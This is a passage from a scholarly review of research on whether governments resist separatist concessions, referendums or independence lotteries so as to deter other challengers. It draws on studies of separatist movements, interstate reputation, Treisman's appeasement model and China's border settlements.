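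A newer dataset, *SDM 2.0*, could make such tests easier. It covers 502 movements in 124 countries between 1945 and 2020. It records every movement's demands, armed conflicts and dealings with the state, whereas the first version had details of demands and concessions for only 106 movements. It also maps the territory each movement claims and estimates its economic value, so researchers could return to Walter's question about future stakes with better measures. The project plans to make the data public after a first article based on them has appeared. Until then, outsiders have to ask for early access.

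### Fear of a stronger neighbour

A government may have good reason to fight a separatist region even if it has no other potential separatists to deter. Butt (2017) argues in *Security and Separatism in the Contemporary World*, the conclusion to a book on how states respond to separatists, that governments fight when they expect a war after secession, either with the new state or with an existing rival. The government would be in a weaker position in that war because it would have lost land and people, while the separatists would have gained their own army and treasury.

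This is Powell's problem of a stake that makes its winner stronger. Butt thinks a government judges the danger by how hostile its relations with the separatists are and how war-prone the region is. If either looks bad enough, the government uses force. It uses more force if outsiders support the separatists, because that support makes them harder to defeat and makes its leaders and soldiers feel betrayed.

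Butt argues that peaceful separations, such as Norway's from Sweden in 1905, are possible when a government feels safe from later attack. He thinks the Scots have benefited from Britain's unusual security and from not being allied with any of its rivals. Pakistan, at the other extreme, used violence against the Bengalis in 1971, when it also feared India. Butt suggests that the United States might have prevented the genocide by promising Pakistan military aid against India in return for milder treatment of the Bengalis, though he admits that nobody can know.

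Toft and Butt make different predictions about secure countries with many groups, such as Spain. Sambanis and colleagues counted 11 self-determination movements there in 2012, and Butt says Spain has no reason to fear a change of border because it belongs to the European Union and NATO. He therefore found its opposition to Catalan independence awkward for his theory, and wrote that Spanish violence against the movement would be especially surprising. In October 2017, Spanish police used force to stop people voting in an independence referendum that the courts had forbidden.

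A concern about precedent would explain Spain's behaviour better, but Butt's explanation better fits Britain, which let Scotland vote on independence in 2014 even though it also has Welsh and Cornish movements. Two cases can't settle the matter, and Butt offers another explanation for Spain. Catalonia already had so much autonomy that Spain had little left to offer except independence, so the two sides had lost their room for compromise.

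Butt points out two weaknesses in his theory. It assumes that a minority with autonomy will use it to press for more, so it fails if generous autonomy would satisfy the group. He also claims only that fear of a later war is enough to make a government fight, and accepts that there may be other reasons. Reputation could be one of them, which makes the two explanations hard to separate in a country like India. In Kashmir, India faces a movement with Pakistani support, but groups in many other regions of India might also draw conclusions from a concession.

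The difference matters for a lottery because if a government fears a later war, an ally could make the lottery acceptable by promising to defend the government if it lost the draw. That promise would not help a government that worried about its other regions. A government with only one restless region would have no reputational reason to refuse a lottery, but under Butt's argument it would still have a strong reason to.

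### Settling for less than independence

Concessions also depend a great deal on politics within the movement and the government. Cunningham (2014), in *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination*, argues that internal politics affects what each side knows about the other, whether it can trust the other's promises, and when states have the incentive and opportunity to partly accommodate a group.

The Catalan movement, for example, has included organisations that want more autonomy and others that want independence. A government facing such a movement might offer the regional parliament new powers, hoping to satisfy the moderates and isolate the rest. Or it might make no offer because it doubted that the moderates could make the others keep a deal. A government could therefore settle with one region and refuse another whether or not it cared about its reputation.

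Governments that make concessions to separatists usually offer something short of independence. Of the 303 concessions that Sambanis and colleagues found in their random sample, 242 concerned autonomy and 51 concerned cultural rights such as language and religion. Only ten concerned independence, and one of those was Morocco's 1988 agreement to hold a referendum in Western Sahara, which never took place.

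A lottery for independence puts the whole territory at risk, so it has more in common with those ten concessions than with the other 293. The best available evidence does not support the claim that governments with many ethnic groups are less willing to accommodate separatists in general. But ten cases are too few to show whether such governments are less willing to risk losing a region altogether, which is what Toft's argument is about. A government might grant autonomy freely because doing so does little damage to its reputation, and still refuse any procedure that could end in independence.

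## Does a concession to one group bring demands from others?

A government that refuses a lottery to deter other regions assumes that those regions would make demands if it agreed. Researchers have tested this assumption on other kinds of concessions. They follow ethnic groups year by year and check whether a group becomes more likely to make a claim or take up arms after its government makes a concession to another.

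### Two studies with opposite results

Walter's *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006) used data on all ethnic groups between 1940 and 2000 and found that groups were significantly more likely to seek self-determination if their government had given in to earlier separatists. They were also more likely to do so if the government was unlikely to face further ethnic challengers. This fits the chain-store model, in which defenders concede once few challengers are left. Grievances and opportunity also affected whether groups sought self-determination.

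Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, looked for the same pattern after territorial concessions around the world between 1989 and 2004 and found no domino effect within countries or across borders. She thought a concession could spread conflict either by inspiring other groups in general or by signaling that this particular government gives way. Only inspiration could spread conflict across borders, because if Spain let Catalonia go, for example, Corsicans would learn nothing about France's resolve.

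### Concessions that follow a war

In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun try to explain the disagreement. They draw two predictions from Walter's condition that a reputation carries over only between similar situations. A concession should encourage rebellion only if the government made it after fighting, because only then does it show that rebellion works. It should also encourage only aggrieved groups, which they define as those with no autonomy and no share in the central government.

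The first prediction conflicts with another reading of the theory. In her 2009 book, Walter argued that governments fight early challengers to show that nobody gets a concession without suffering casualties. On that view, a government that gives something away without a fight invites demands from everyone, some of whom will turn violent once it refuses. A lottery agreed in peacetime would therefore be dangerous, although it would be safe if Bormann and Savun are right.

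They support their view with an example from India. In the 1950s, several largely peaceful movements in the Hindu heartland asked for states drawn along linguistic lines. Prime Minister Nehru conceded only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups then asked for states, but none of them organised an armed revolt. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread through the north-east. In 1989 a rebel leader of the Bodo people listed three accords that Delhi had signed with armed groups and concluded that it negotiated "only with those groups that show their force".

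The rebel leader had an obvious motive for saying that Delhi had left him no choice. The example also compares two regions, and the Nagas in the north-east were already fighting the Indian state under Nehru, so the difference in policy may not fully explain the difference in outcome. Bormann and Savun's statistical evidence is therefore more important.

Bormann and Savun's study covers 723 ethnic groups from 1946 to 2013, in 120 countries that each had more than two groups. The data come from Ethnic Power Relations, which records each year whether a group has regional autonomy and whether it has representatives in the cabinet or an equivalent body. The dataset also includes groups that never made a demand. Bormann and Savun counted a rise in a group's status as a concession and found 296, mostly to groups that had not fought.

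They then asked whether other groups in the same country started a civil war over territory, meaning a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year after two years without fighting. They assumed that the effect of a concession halves every three years. They also allowed for each group's size, status and past wars, and for the country's wealth, population, number of ethnic groups and other current wars.

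The table converts their estimates into the number by which a new concession multiplies an observing group's odds of starting such a war in a given year. A value of 1 means no effect.

| What the group observes | Another group gains autonomy | Another group joins the government |
|---|---|---|
| Concession after fighting | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Concession without fighting | 0.7 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) |
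| Concession after fighting, observer has a grievance | 15 | 15 |
| Concession after fighting, observer has no such grievance | 0.7 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) |

For a share in the central government, only groups that lack one count as aggrieved, whether or not they have autonomy.

Because civil wars are rare, a fifteenfold increase in risk amounts to only a few percentage points. In the first year after a government grants autonomy to a group that has fought it, the chance that another aggrieved group will start a war rises by a little over 2.5 percentage points. This effect almost disappears after ten years. When a group wins a place in government, the first-year increase is just under two points.

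The results for peaceful concessions are much less certain than the table suggests. For autonomy, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 3.5, so a peaceful grant might cut the odds of rebellion by about 85 per cent or more than triple them. Bormann and Savun acknowledge that the difference between autonomy granted before and after fighting is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. They have good evidence that concessions after a war can spread conflict, but weaker evidence that peaceful ones don't.

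The way a war ended also mattered. When the government won but granted autonomy anyway, other groups became much more likely to rebel, perhaps because they concluded that even losing a war could bring concessions. When the rebels won and gained autonomy, no other group rebelled. A simple theory of resolve would predict the reverse, because a government that has just won a war has shown it is willing to fight. Perhaps no one rebelled after a rebel victory because the victors joined the government and brought their army with them, which made the new government harder to challenge.

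### How far this reconciles the earlier results

Bormann and Savun explain Forsberg's result partly by the fact that she studied only the years after 1989. In their data, grants of autonomy encouraged rebellion mostly before 1990. Concessions of a share in the central government had an effect only after 1990, but she did not count those. She also averaged over all groups, so including satisfied groups could have hidden the response of aggrieved ones. Walter and Toft both used the Minorities at Risk dataset, which contains a disproportionate number of aggrieved groups and would therefore show a stronger response.

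The distinction between peaceful and violent concessions explains less of the disagreement between the studies. Forsberg counted only concessions that followed an armed rebellion, which is where Bormann and Savun expect an effect. Bormann and Savun also describe Walter's article inconsistently. In one passage they describe her as counting both kinds of concession, but in a footnote they describe her as counting only those made to violent challengers. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from differences in the period and the mix of groups studied.

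The theory should hold in any decade, so it also does not easily explain why the effect changed after 1990. Bormann and Savun point to the superpowers, which propped up narrow regimes during the Cold War and spared them from having to share power. That can explain why governments made fewer such concessions, but it is less clear how it explains why groups stopped responding to grants of autonomy.

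### Does fighting keep other groups quiet?

A government that fights instead of conceding may provoke the rebellions it hoped to prevent. In Bormann and Savun's model, a group's odds of starting a war are about twice as high if the government is already at war with another group. *A Slippery Slope* (Bormann and Hammond, 2016) studied this effect in multi-ethnic countries that had armed conflict between 1946 and 2006. It found that new ethnic wars were more likely close to existing ones and when the government faced more rebel groups or longer rebellions.

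Almost 60 per cent of civil wars begin while the same government is fighting somebody else. One war may lead to another for several reasons. Armies that don't know the local area may hurt bystanders from other groups, and police sent to contain the rebels may make new enemies. A neighbour's revolt may show aggrieved groups that resistance is possible. A long war may also use up soldiers and money and show that the government cannot win.

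Fighting also can't deter people who don't know about it. Bormann and Hammond cite the historian Ramachandra Guha, who observed that few Indians outside the north-east knew of the Naga war in the 1950s. Governments often have reasons to keep a rebellion out of the news, especially if it is going badly, but a war they conceal doesn't improve their reputation in distant regions.

None of this proves that refusal fails, since even more groups might have rebelled if these governments had given way at the start. One result in Bormann and Savun's study also looks like deterrence. Doubling the number of ethnic groups in a country cut each group's odds of rebelling by about four-fifths. They read this as support for Walter's claim that groups expect governments of diverse countries to resist. But the 2018 re-analysis of government responses found no general sign that diverse countries concede less,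 so groups that expected more resistance there would have been mistaken. Diverse countries may have fewer rebellions per group for some other reason.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

The ideal test would randomly assign governments to concede or refuse, but in reality governments choose, which can bias comparisons in either direction. A government that expects trouble from several regions may give autonomy to the most dangerous one and then face revolts from the others. The concession would seem to have caused those revolts, even though they would have happened anyway. Alternatively, a government may concede only when it is confident that no other group will follow. Further demands would then seem rare because governments that feared them had refused to concede.

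In Bormann and Savun's results, an autonomy grant of either kind seemed to multiply the odds of rebellion by about 15 before they allowed for differences between groups and countries, and by about 4 afterwards. They also compared each group with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything about the group that stays the same, and still found the effect. But this comparison can't remove the influence of a sudden crisis that leads a government to concede and other groups to rebel in the same year.

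A shared cause can also make several groups rise at the same time. Sambanis and colleagues counted five self-determination movements in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s and 68 in 1991. Some of these groups surely watched what others obtained, but all of them lived under a collapsing state that had relaxed its censorship. The order in which such groups organise is therefore weak evidence that one group's gains prompted another's demands. Estonians may have organised before Tatars because they were better prepared, and the Tatars might have organised without their example.

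*Domino Secessions* (Lacroix, Mitchener and Oosterlinck, 2023) examines the prices of American state bonds before the Civil War. Investors revised their view of which states might secede when Abraham Lincoln won the presidency, and again each time a state left. This is good evidence that observers treat one secession as information about whether others will follow. But no government had conceded anything to these states. Investors also took into account that states leaving together could share the costs of a new country. Sharing costs would make secession spread even if nobody had learned anything about Washington's resolve.

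The hardest problem is that a deterred challenge leaves no record. A group that decided against rebelling looks the same as one that never considered it. Bormann and Savun include quiet groups, so they can compare groups that see a concession with groups that don't, but this doesn't show how many in each set fear the government and how many are content.

Peaceful demands also need separate treatment, because a study of rebellions misses them. In Sambanis and colleagues' data, violent movements took an average of six and a half years to turn violent. Bormann and Savun assume that a concession's weight halves every three years, so by then it would have about 22 per cent of its original weight. Their main results held when they tried other rates of decay, but they could still easily miss cases where a concession led slowly to a demand and then to war.

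### Telangana, Sidama and Aceh

Individual cases can show demands that a count of wars leaves out. On 9 December 2009, after a hunger strike by the politician K. Chandrashekar Rao and large protests, the Indian government announced that it would begin creating a state of Telangana from part of Andhra Pradesh. Within days, supporters of a separate Gorkhaland in the hills of West Bengal began their own fasts, and the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh called for new states to be formed from parts of hers. Protests in Andhra Pradesh made the government hesitate. When the ruling Congress party endorsed Telangana again in July 2013, Gorkha, Bodo and Karbi groups renewed their campaigns with strikes and some violence.

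Telangana became a state in June 2014. By the end of 2025, none of the groups that had followed its example had obtained a state of their own. Their demands were much older than the announcement about Telangana, and there had already been a violent campaign for Gorkhaland in the 1980s. The concession seems to have affected when these groups pressed their demands more than whether they had any.

In Ethiopia, the Sidama people voted on 20 November 2019 to leave the multi-ethnic Southern region and form their own, which came into being in June 2020. A South West region separated in November 2021, and in August 2023 the remainder split into South Ethiopia and Central Ethiopia. From the timing alone, it looks as if each separation led to the next.

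But several of the other zones had asked for regions of their own before the Sidama voted, so the vote didn't start these claims, though it probably strengthened them. Ethiopia's constitution gives every ethnic group the right to seek its own region, and the political opening after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in April 2018 encouraged many groups to use that right at about the same time. The government also did not give later claimants their own regions, as it had the Sidama. It combined zones into larger regions, even though the Wolayta, for example, wanted one to themselves.

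Indonesia's concession to Aceh was not followed by the expected wave of demands from other groups. In August 2005, after almost 30 years of intermittent war, the government agreed to give the province extensive self-government, and the rebels dropped their demand for independence. No other province began a separatist war in the following 20 years. An insurgency in Papua continued and later intensified, but it had begun decades before the Aceh agreement, so the agreement is hard to blame for it.

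Aceh received its concession after fighting, which makes it an exception to the simplest version of Bormann and Savun's argument. It may fit the version with grievances better, because Indonesia's decentralisation had already given other regions more power. The tsunami of December 2004, which devastated Aceh, also made the settlement look unusual and hard for others to copy. The two cases with waves involved largely peaceful campaigns for new units inside a federation, and other groups responded mainly with more campaigns. Together the cases suggest that a government that makes a peaceful concession can be fairly safe from new wars but still face many new demands.

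### What other regions would learn from a lottery

If a government and a region agreed to a lottery before any fighting, the agreement would resemble the peaceful concessions that did not lead to more rebellions in Bormann and Savun's data. But the government might still face many requests for further lotteries, because regions would not need to rebel if they could get a lottery by asking.

What other groups learn from a lottery could depend on which groups the government allows to enter one. A government that offered a lottery only to regions that could credibly threaten violence would be close to the policy that the Bodo leader described, even if no fighting had begun. Bormann and Savun's peaceful category can't settle this because, as they point out, a group that doesn't fight may still threaten to. A lottery that ended a war would more closely resemble the concessions that encouraged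 other rebellions.

Their estimates also give a rough idea of how many observers would make refusal worthwhile. In the example at the start, the government did better to fight if agreeing to a lottery would lead to more than 0.3 extra challenges. Added up over ten years, the fading effect of autonomy granted after a war is about seven extra rebellions for every 100 aggrieved groups observing. Five such groups would be enough to pass 0.3, and the average country in the sample excluded four groups from its government.

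This calculation probably makes refusal look too attractive, because it compares conceding with making no concession. A government that refuses a lottery may have to fight, and a war raises the risk of rebellion elsewhere. If the government then tires of the war and grants autonomy, it makes the kind of concession that encourages other groups to follow. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out peaceful demands, which could be far more numerous. A government could reduce both risks by giving its other groups autonomy or a share of power before agreeing to a draw, since groups with either showed no sign of following a neighbour that gained autonomy.

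Observers who care about the government's resolve should respond when it agrees to the lottery, because they learn nothing more about its willingness to fight from the result. Telangana is consistent with this, since other groups acted on the announcement of the new state, more than four years before it existed. If the same happened with a lottery, a government could win the draw and keep the region but still face demands for lotteries from other groups.

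The result could also matter because a region that wins becomes an independent country, which may inspire its neighbours and give them an ally or a trading partner. The American bond prices moved each time a state seceded, even though investors had already reacted to Lincoln's election. A region that loses and accepts the result would show the others that a lottery can leave them with nothing.

The existing data can't separate the effect of agreeing to a lottery from the effect of losing it, because they record a concession only when a group's status changes. A government that agreed to a lottery and won would not appear in them. A government with a 60 per cent chance of winning would risk new demands only four times in ten if other groups responded mainly to the result, but every time if they responded to the agreement.

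## Does backing down invite challenges between states?

Records of disputes between states go back two centuries, so researchers have many more cases to study than for separatist conflicts. If Schelling's argument about interdependent threats is right, a state that backs down in one dispute will face more challenges in others. Beginning in the 1990s, several political scientists searched the archives for leaders who judged their opponents by whether they had backed down before, and found surprisingly few.

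### The case against reputation

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychological research into how people explain behaviour. He argued that people tend to attribute a rival's act to its character when they dislike the act, and to its circumstances when they welcome it. If a rival stands firm, its opponents conclude that it is stubborn by nature. If it backs down, they conclude that it had little choice, and they don't expect it to back down again. Mercer therefore held that a state can gain a reputation for resolve among its rivals, but not one for weakness.

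Mercer studied the crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911 and over Bosnia in 1908–09. Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909, four years after losing a war with Japan, so its rivals could attribute the retreat to the state of its army rather than to timidity.

If Mercer is right, regions that want lotteries would attribute a government's agreement to hold one to the government's circumstances, so agreeing would do little harm to its reputation. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), drawing on earlier work, object in *Revisiting Reputation* that circumstances can recur. If regions thought a government had agreed because its army was busy elsewhere, they would know to make their own demands the next time it was busy.

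Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He examined how German leaders assessed Britain and France in 1938–39, and how American leaders assessed the Soviet Union during the Berlin crises of 1958–61 and the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Press found no sign that this made American officials take his later threats less seriously.

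The German case is less clear. In August 1939, Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way a year earlier. But he also spoke about the weakness of British and French forces and Germany's coming pact with the Soviet Union, which fits Press's account.

Ted Hopf reached a similar conclusion about Soviet leaders in *Peripheral Visions* (1994). They drew no conclusions from American behaviour in poorer and more distant countries about how the United States would act in Europe or East Asia. This contradicts the strongest version of Schelling's argument.

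### Looking before the crisis

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think these studies looked for reputation at the wrong time. A leader deciding whether to start a dispute has to rely on the opponent's past behaviour. Once a crisis begins, the leader can watch troop movements and negotiations, but the past has already shaped the leader's view of what the opponent cares about. The leader may then say only that the opponent has little interest in the issue, without mentioning the earlier retreat that suggested it. Press would count this as reasoning about interests, even though it was based on reputation.

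Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is their main example. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had preferred bargaining to force in colonial matters since the Suez crisis of 1956, and he saw its conduct over Rhodesia as the latest proof. He expected Britain to bargain over the Falklands too. Argentine officials discussed these precedents before they invaded, so a historian who read only the records from the invasion onwards would find little about them.

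To test the argument more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they asked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. They assumed either reputation fades steadily over ten years.

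They left stalemates, compromises and defeats out of their main measures because observers could interpret these outcomes in different ways. Egypt, for example, lost the 1973 war against Israel but showed considerable resolve by starting it.

The table compares a state that yielded or won in the previous year with one that had not done so for ten years.

| What the state did | Its chance of facing a new challenge |
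|---|---|
| Yielded | More than 2.5 times as high |
| Yielded, after allowing for its number of recent disputes | More than twice as high |
| Yielded, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 1.6 times as high |
| Yielded over territory (new challenges over territory only) | More than 15 times as high |
| Fought and won | About two-thirds as high |

The third result matters most for lotteries because it shows how onlookers behave. In the example at the start, a government did better to fight if agreeing to a lottery would bring more than 0.3 extra challenges. A 60 per cent increase that fades steadily over ten years adds about 3.3 years' worth of challenges, so a state that onlookers would otherwise challenge once every 11 years would face 0.3 extra. Many states could pass that threshold, but most of the disputes behind this result were much smaller than a demand for a whole province.

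These figures may also overstate the effect of yielding because, as in the separatist data, a sudden crisis could cause both a retreat and later challenges. The effect remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for military and economic strength and compared each pair of states only with itself at other times. But they don't report excluding the original opponent from their analysis of territorial disputes, so part of the fifteenfold increase may come from the same rival making another challenge over the same border.

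The evidence that winning a fight deters challengers is weaker. The effect is close to zero unless the analysis controls for how many disputes the state has recently been in. A government that refuses a lottery also can't be sure of winning if it fights, and there is much less evidence about the reputation of states that fight and lose.

Earlier studies by Paul Huth and colleagues found that giving way hurt a state in later dealings with the same opponent, but so did bullying. Vesna Danilovic found that a great power's interests in a dispute predicted better than its reputation whether it could protect a smaller state. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results are partly consistent with hers, since several measures of power and geography had larger effects than past retreats.

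A critic in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, accepted that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. Coercing another country is harder than discouraging demands, which is all that a government with restless regions has to do.

### Does a reputation belong to the leader or the state?

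Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down faced about the same increase in challenges whether or not the leader responsible was still in office. They found no sign that other states forget a government's concessions after an election.

Leaders seem to matter somewhat more in experiments. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth 2018) reports two survey experiments, one about an abstract dispute and one about a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran. Respondents attached much of a reputation to the country and a moderate part to its leader. Renshon and colleagues argue that a leader's own record matters most when the leader strongly influences the decision.

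The two findings are compatible because a moderate effect on survey answers could be too small to detect in records of real disputes. Danielle Lupton's book *Reputation for Resolve* also argues for paying more attention to individual leaders. In a roundtable on the book published by the Robert Jervis International Security Studies Forum (RJISSF), one contributor thought it important but described the wider debate as unresolved.

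If reputations belong mostly to states, a president who agrees to a lottery shortly before leaving office passes most of the damage to successors. Presidents may therefore accept lotteries that are bad for the state in the long run. If leaders have reputations too, regions may learn less from a lottery that a parliament or court imposed on a reluctant president than from one the president chose.

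### States with several rivals

A state with several rivals is the closest international parallel to a government with many restless regions. *Multiple Audiences and Reputation Building in International Conflicts* (Clare and Danilovic, 2010) argues that such a state has an incentive to build a reputation for resolve if it has failed in past disputes. Clare and Danilovic found that, among states with long-standing rivalries, those that had backed down in a crisis were more likely to start a dispute later.

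This differs from Kreps and Wilson's model, in which one concession permanently destroys a defender's reputation. States apparently believe they can repair the damage. In May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon, President Ford responded forcefully when Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, partly to show that the United States still had resolve after Vietnam. If a lottery harmed a government's reputation, the government might likewise look for a fight elsewhere, and could end up in a different war from the one it had avoided.

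Clare and Danilovic show how states behave, but not whether that behaviour persuades anyone. Mercier, Silve and Tremblay-Auger (2023) study both in *Building Reputation: Proxy Wars and Transnational Identities*, applying the chain-store model to states that support rebels abroad. A state might back a rebellion in one neighbouring country so that others, fearing the same, treat its ethnic kin well.

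In data from 1946 to 2010, a state was more likely to support rebels from its own ethnic group if it had ethnic kin in more neighbouring countries. Groups whose potential sponsor had kin in more neighbouring countries also had more political representation on average, as the theory predicts if their governments fear the sponsor. But a state with kin in many countries may care more about them, which would also make its threats more believable.

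Mercier and colleagues quote a warning from *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) that nobody can observe beliefs and motives directly and that people may misstate them for strategic reasons. This is a particular problem when leaders explain wars, because a president who says a war will deter other enemies may believe it, or may think it sounds better than the real reason.

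### Conceding to one challenger to deter another

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that a state with many potential challengers should sometimes give way to one of them. Wars use up soldiers and money, so a government that fights its first challenger may be unable to fight the second. In the standard chain-store model, by contrast, a defender can fight repeatedly without becoming weaker.

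His model has a central government and two regions, which decide in turn whether to pay a tax. Suppose the tax is 15 and a fight costs each side 10. A tough government that fights collects the tax and nets 5, while a weak one collects nothing and loses 10. The regions think there is an 80 per cent chance that the government is tough.

If wars didn't drain the government's resources, fighting the first region could deter the second. A tough government would then get 5 from the first and 15 from the second, 20 in total. Suppose instead that a first war halves what the government could collect in a second war, from 15 to 7.5. That is less than the 10 it would lose by fighting, so the second region can safely refuse to pay.

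A government that concedes to the first region keeps its strength. A tough government would still gain 5 by fighting the second region, so its threat to fight is credible. The second region would lose 25 by challenging a tough government and nothing by challenging a weak one. Its average loss from a challenge would be 20, so it prefers to pay the tax of 15.

| | Fight the first region | Concede to the first region |
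|---|---|---|
| Tough government: from the first region | 5 | 0 |
| Tough government: from the second region | 0 | 15 |
| Tough government: total | 5 | 15 |
| Weak government: total | −10 | 15 |

Both kinds of government do better by conceding to the first region, so the second region learns nothing about the government's resolve from the concession. Treisman concludes that a state can concede when fighting would do it great harm without suggesting that it would also concede when fighting would do it little harm. In his view, an American concession to a nuclear-armed North Korea would not have shown that the United States lacked the resolve to fight states without nuclear weapons.

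The argument works only if the government already has a fairly good reputation. In this example, the second region pays only if it thinks the government is at least 60 per cent likely to be tough. Fighting must also use up a large share of the government's resources. A chain store with hundreds of small branches could sustain many price wars, so the model suits it less well than it suits a government that can barely manage two wars at once.

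Treisman also found that a government has more reason to concede early if its later challengers have little to lose by fighting. Such challengers make it more important to have an army left, and this outweighs any increase in the value of a tough reputation.

His model has no lottery. A lottery with the first region would spare the army, as a concession does, and the government might keep the region. But in this example the first region has no reason to accept a lottery, because it knows that the government would rather concede than fight.

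Treisman's main example of successful appeasement is Britain's dealings with the United States. Between 1895 and the early 1900s, Britain submitted a dispute over Venezuela's border to arbitration, accepted an American right to build a canal across Central America, and largely gave way over the Alaska-Canada border. Britain had more dangerous rivals in France and Russia, and the Boer War later tied down 300,000 of its troops. In 1898, when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan, the Royal Navy prepared for war and France backed down.

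France evidently didn't think Britain had lost its resolve. But only the Venezuelan concession came before Fashoda, so we can't tell from the episode how France would have reacted to the other two. The Venezuelan case is still useful because Britain agreed to let outsiders decide, which is more like a lottery than handing over the land would have been.

Spain under Philip IV took the opposite approach. His ministers believed that losing one possession would lead to the loss of others, and in 1625 the president of the Council of Finance said that preserving reputation mattered more than the lack of money. Spain intervened in Bohemia and Italy and renewed its war with the Dutch. The intervention in Italy drew money away from the Netherlands, where Spanish army spending fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and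 occupied part of Brazil in 1630. Catalonia and Portugal rebelled in 1640, partly because Madrid was trying to raise more revenue for its wars.

Treisman doesn't present these two cases as a test, and Spain also suffered from plague, drought and economic depression. But the cases show how a government can damage its ability to deter challengers by trying to prove its resolve. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that new ethnic wars are more common when a government is already fighting long rebellions.

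### China's border settlements

China had more reason than most states to worry about setting a precedent, since it had 23 territorial disputes after 1949, many of them at the same time. Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, found that China still offered substantial compromises in 17 of them and usually accepted less than half of the disputed land. In the early 1960s, it received 18 per cent in its settlement with Burma and 6 per cent in its settlement with Nepal. Fravel thinks this casts doubt on the idea that reputation explains why territorial disputes are so hard to settle.

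His own explanation is that Chinese leaders gave up land when they felt insecure at home. Most of the disputed borders ran through areas where ethnic minorities lived and the state was weak. After the 1959 revolt in Tibet, China made territorial concessions to its neighbours so that they would recognise its rule there and deny help to rebels. It gave up land partly to strengthen its hold on its own restless regions, much as Treisman would recommend.

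The pattern depended heavily on what was at stake:

| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Land frontiers | 16 | 16 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 |
| Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao | 3 | 0 |

Chinese leaders saw Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao as parts of the nation that they had to recover in full. China never offered a compromise over any of these territories, and the disputes over them are the most like those a lottery is supposed to solve. The territories' importance to the Communist Party's legitimacy is enough to explain why China didn't compromise, so these disputes provide little evidence about reputation either way.

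The frontier settlements are better evidence that a state can make many concessions without refusing the next one for fear of precedent. But China received something in return, and dividing a mountain range is very different from risking a province. China also fought a war with India in late 1962, shortly before it settled its borders with Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. A defender of the reputation argument could say that the war made these concessions safe, since nobody could attribute them to an unwillingness to fight.

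### What onlookers would make of a lottery

Other challengers can learn from a lottery only if they hear about it. Governments have often made concessions in secret, and even a public adjustment to a remote border may attract little attention. A lottery for a province would be so unusual that almost everyone with a similar claim would notice. If lotteries became routine, each one would attract less attention.

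Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's main estimates compare states that yielded with states that did not. A government that agrees to a lottery has neither yielded nor won, and its decision resembles the compromises they set aside as ambiguous. Their estimates therefore can't show how much a lottery would harm a government's reputation. It might do much less harm than an outright retreat if other states could see that the government's army was ready to fight, or just as much if the government agreed only after the region had threatened war.

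Finally, onlookers would have to see the lottery as relevant to their own disputes. Foreign states with a quarrel over trade would probably learn little from it, since even retreats in other kinds of dispute had no clear effect on territorial challenges. Another region of the same country is a much closer match, because it faces the same government and also wants territory. So a government that can safely settle a border dispute with a neighbour by lottery may still have good reason to refuse a lottery to one of its own regions.

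## Do governments with many potential challengers also refuse courts and referendums?

Governments are rarely offered a lottery. The closest substitutes are independence referendums and rulings by international courts. Both can settle who gets a territory without fighting, and a government that agrees to either may lose. If governments refuse lotteries to deter later challengers, those with many potential challengers should also be reluctant to accept referendums and court rulings.

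### How a vote or a ruling differs from a draw

A region wins a referendum because most of its voters want to leave, and a state wins in court because a treaty or map better supports its claim. Other claimants can follow only if they also have a majority or a legal case, whereas anyone who enters a lottery has some chance of winning. A government should therefore fear the precedent set by a lottery more than one set by a vote or a ruling, so its willingness to accept votes and rulings doesn't prove that it would accept a lottery.

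A matched lottery also gives a region the same chance of winning as a war would, while its chance in a referendum depends on public opinion. Suppose a region would win a war one time in twenty and a referendum nine times in twenty. If we ignore the effect on other regions, the government should prefer the referendum to war only if its losses from fighting would exceed 40 per cent of the region's value. If the region would never fight, the government can refuse a referendum without risking war.

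A government can also wait until opinion is favourable or hold a vote that it can't lose. In 1973 Britain held a referendum on whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom, without involving the Catholic minority in the decision. Irish nationalist parties called for a boycott, and 99 per cent of the votes favoured the union. In *Pax Populi?*, Germann (2022) describes this vote as a bargaining tactic that made the conflict worse.

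Germann argues that people more readily accept a result they dislike if they think the procedure was fair, and that they judge fairness partly by whether the procedure was impartial and gave them a say. A lottery is impartial but gives nobody a say, so it could be harder to accept than a referendum with the same odds, even for a government with only one region that might challenge it.

### How often governments agree

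Germann studied 290 disputes over autonomy or independence between 1946 and 2012, leaving out anti-colonial struggles. These disputes led to 106 referendums. The state and the separatists agreed to hold 45 of them, and one side held the remaining 61 without the other's consent. Only 11 of the agreed votes were on outright secession, compared with 36 of the one-sided votes. Agreed votes on secession are therefore rare, though more common than lotteries.

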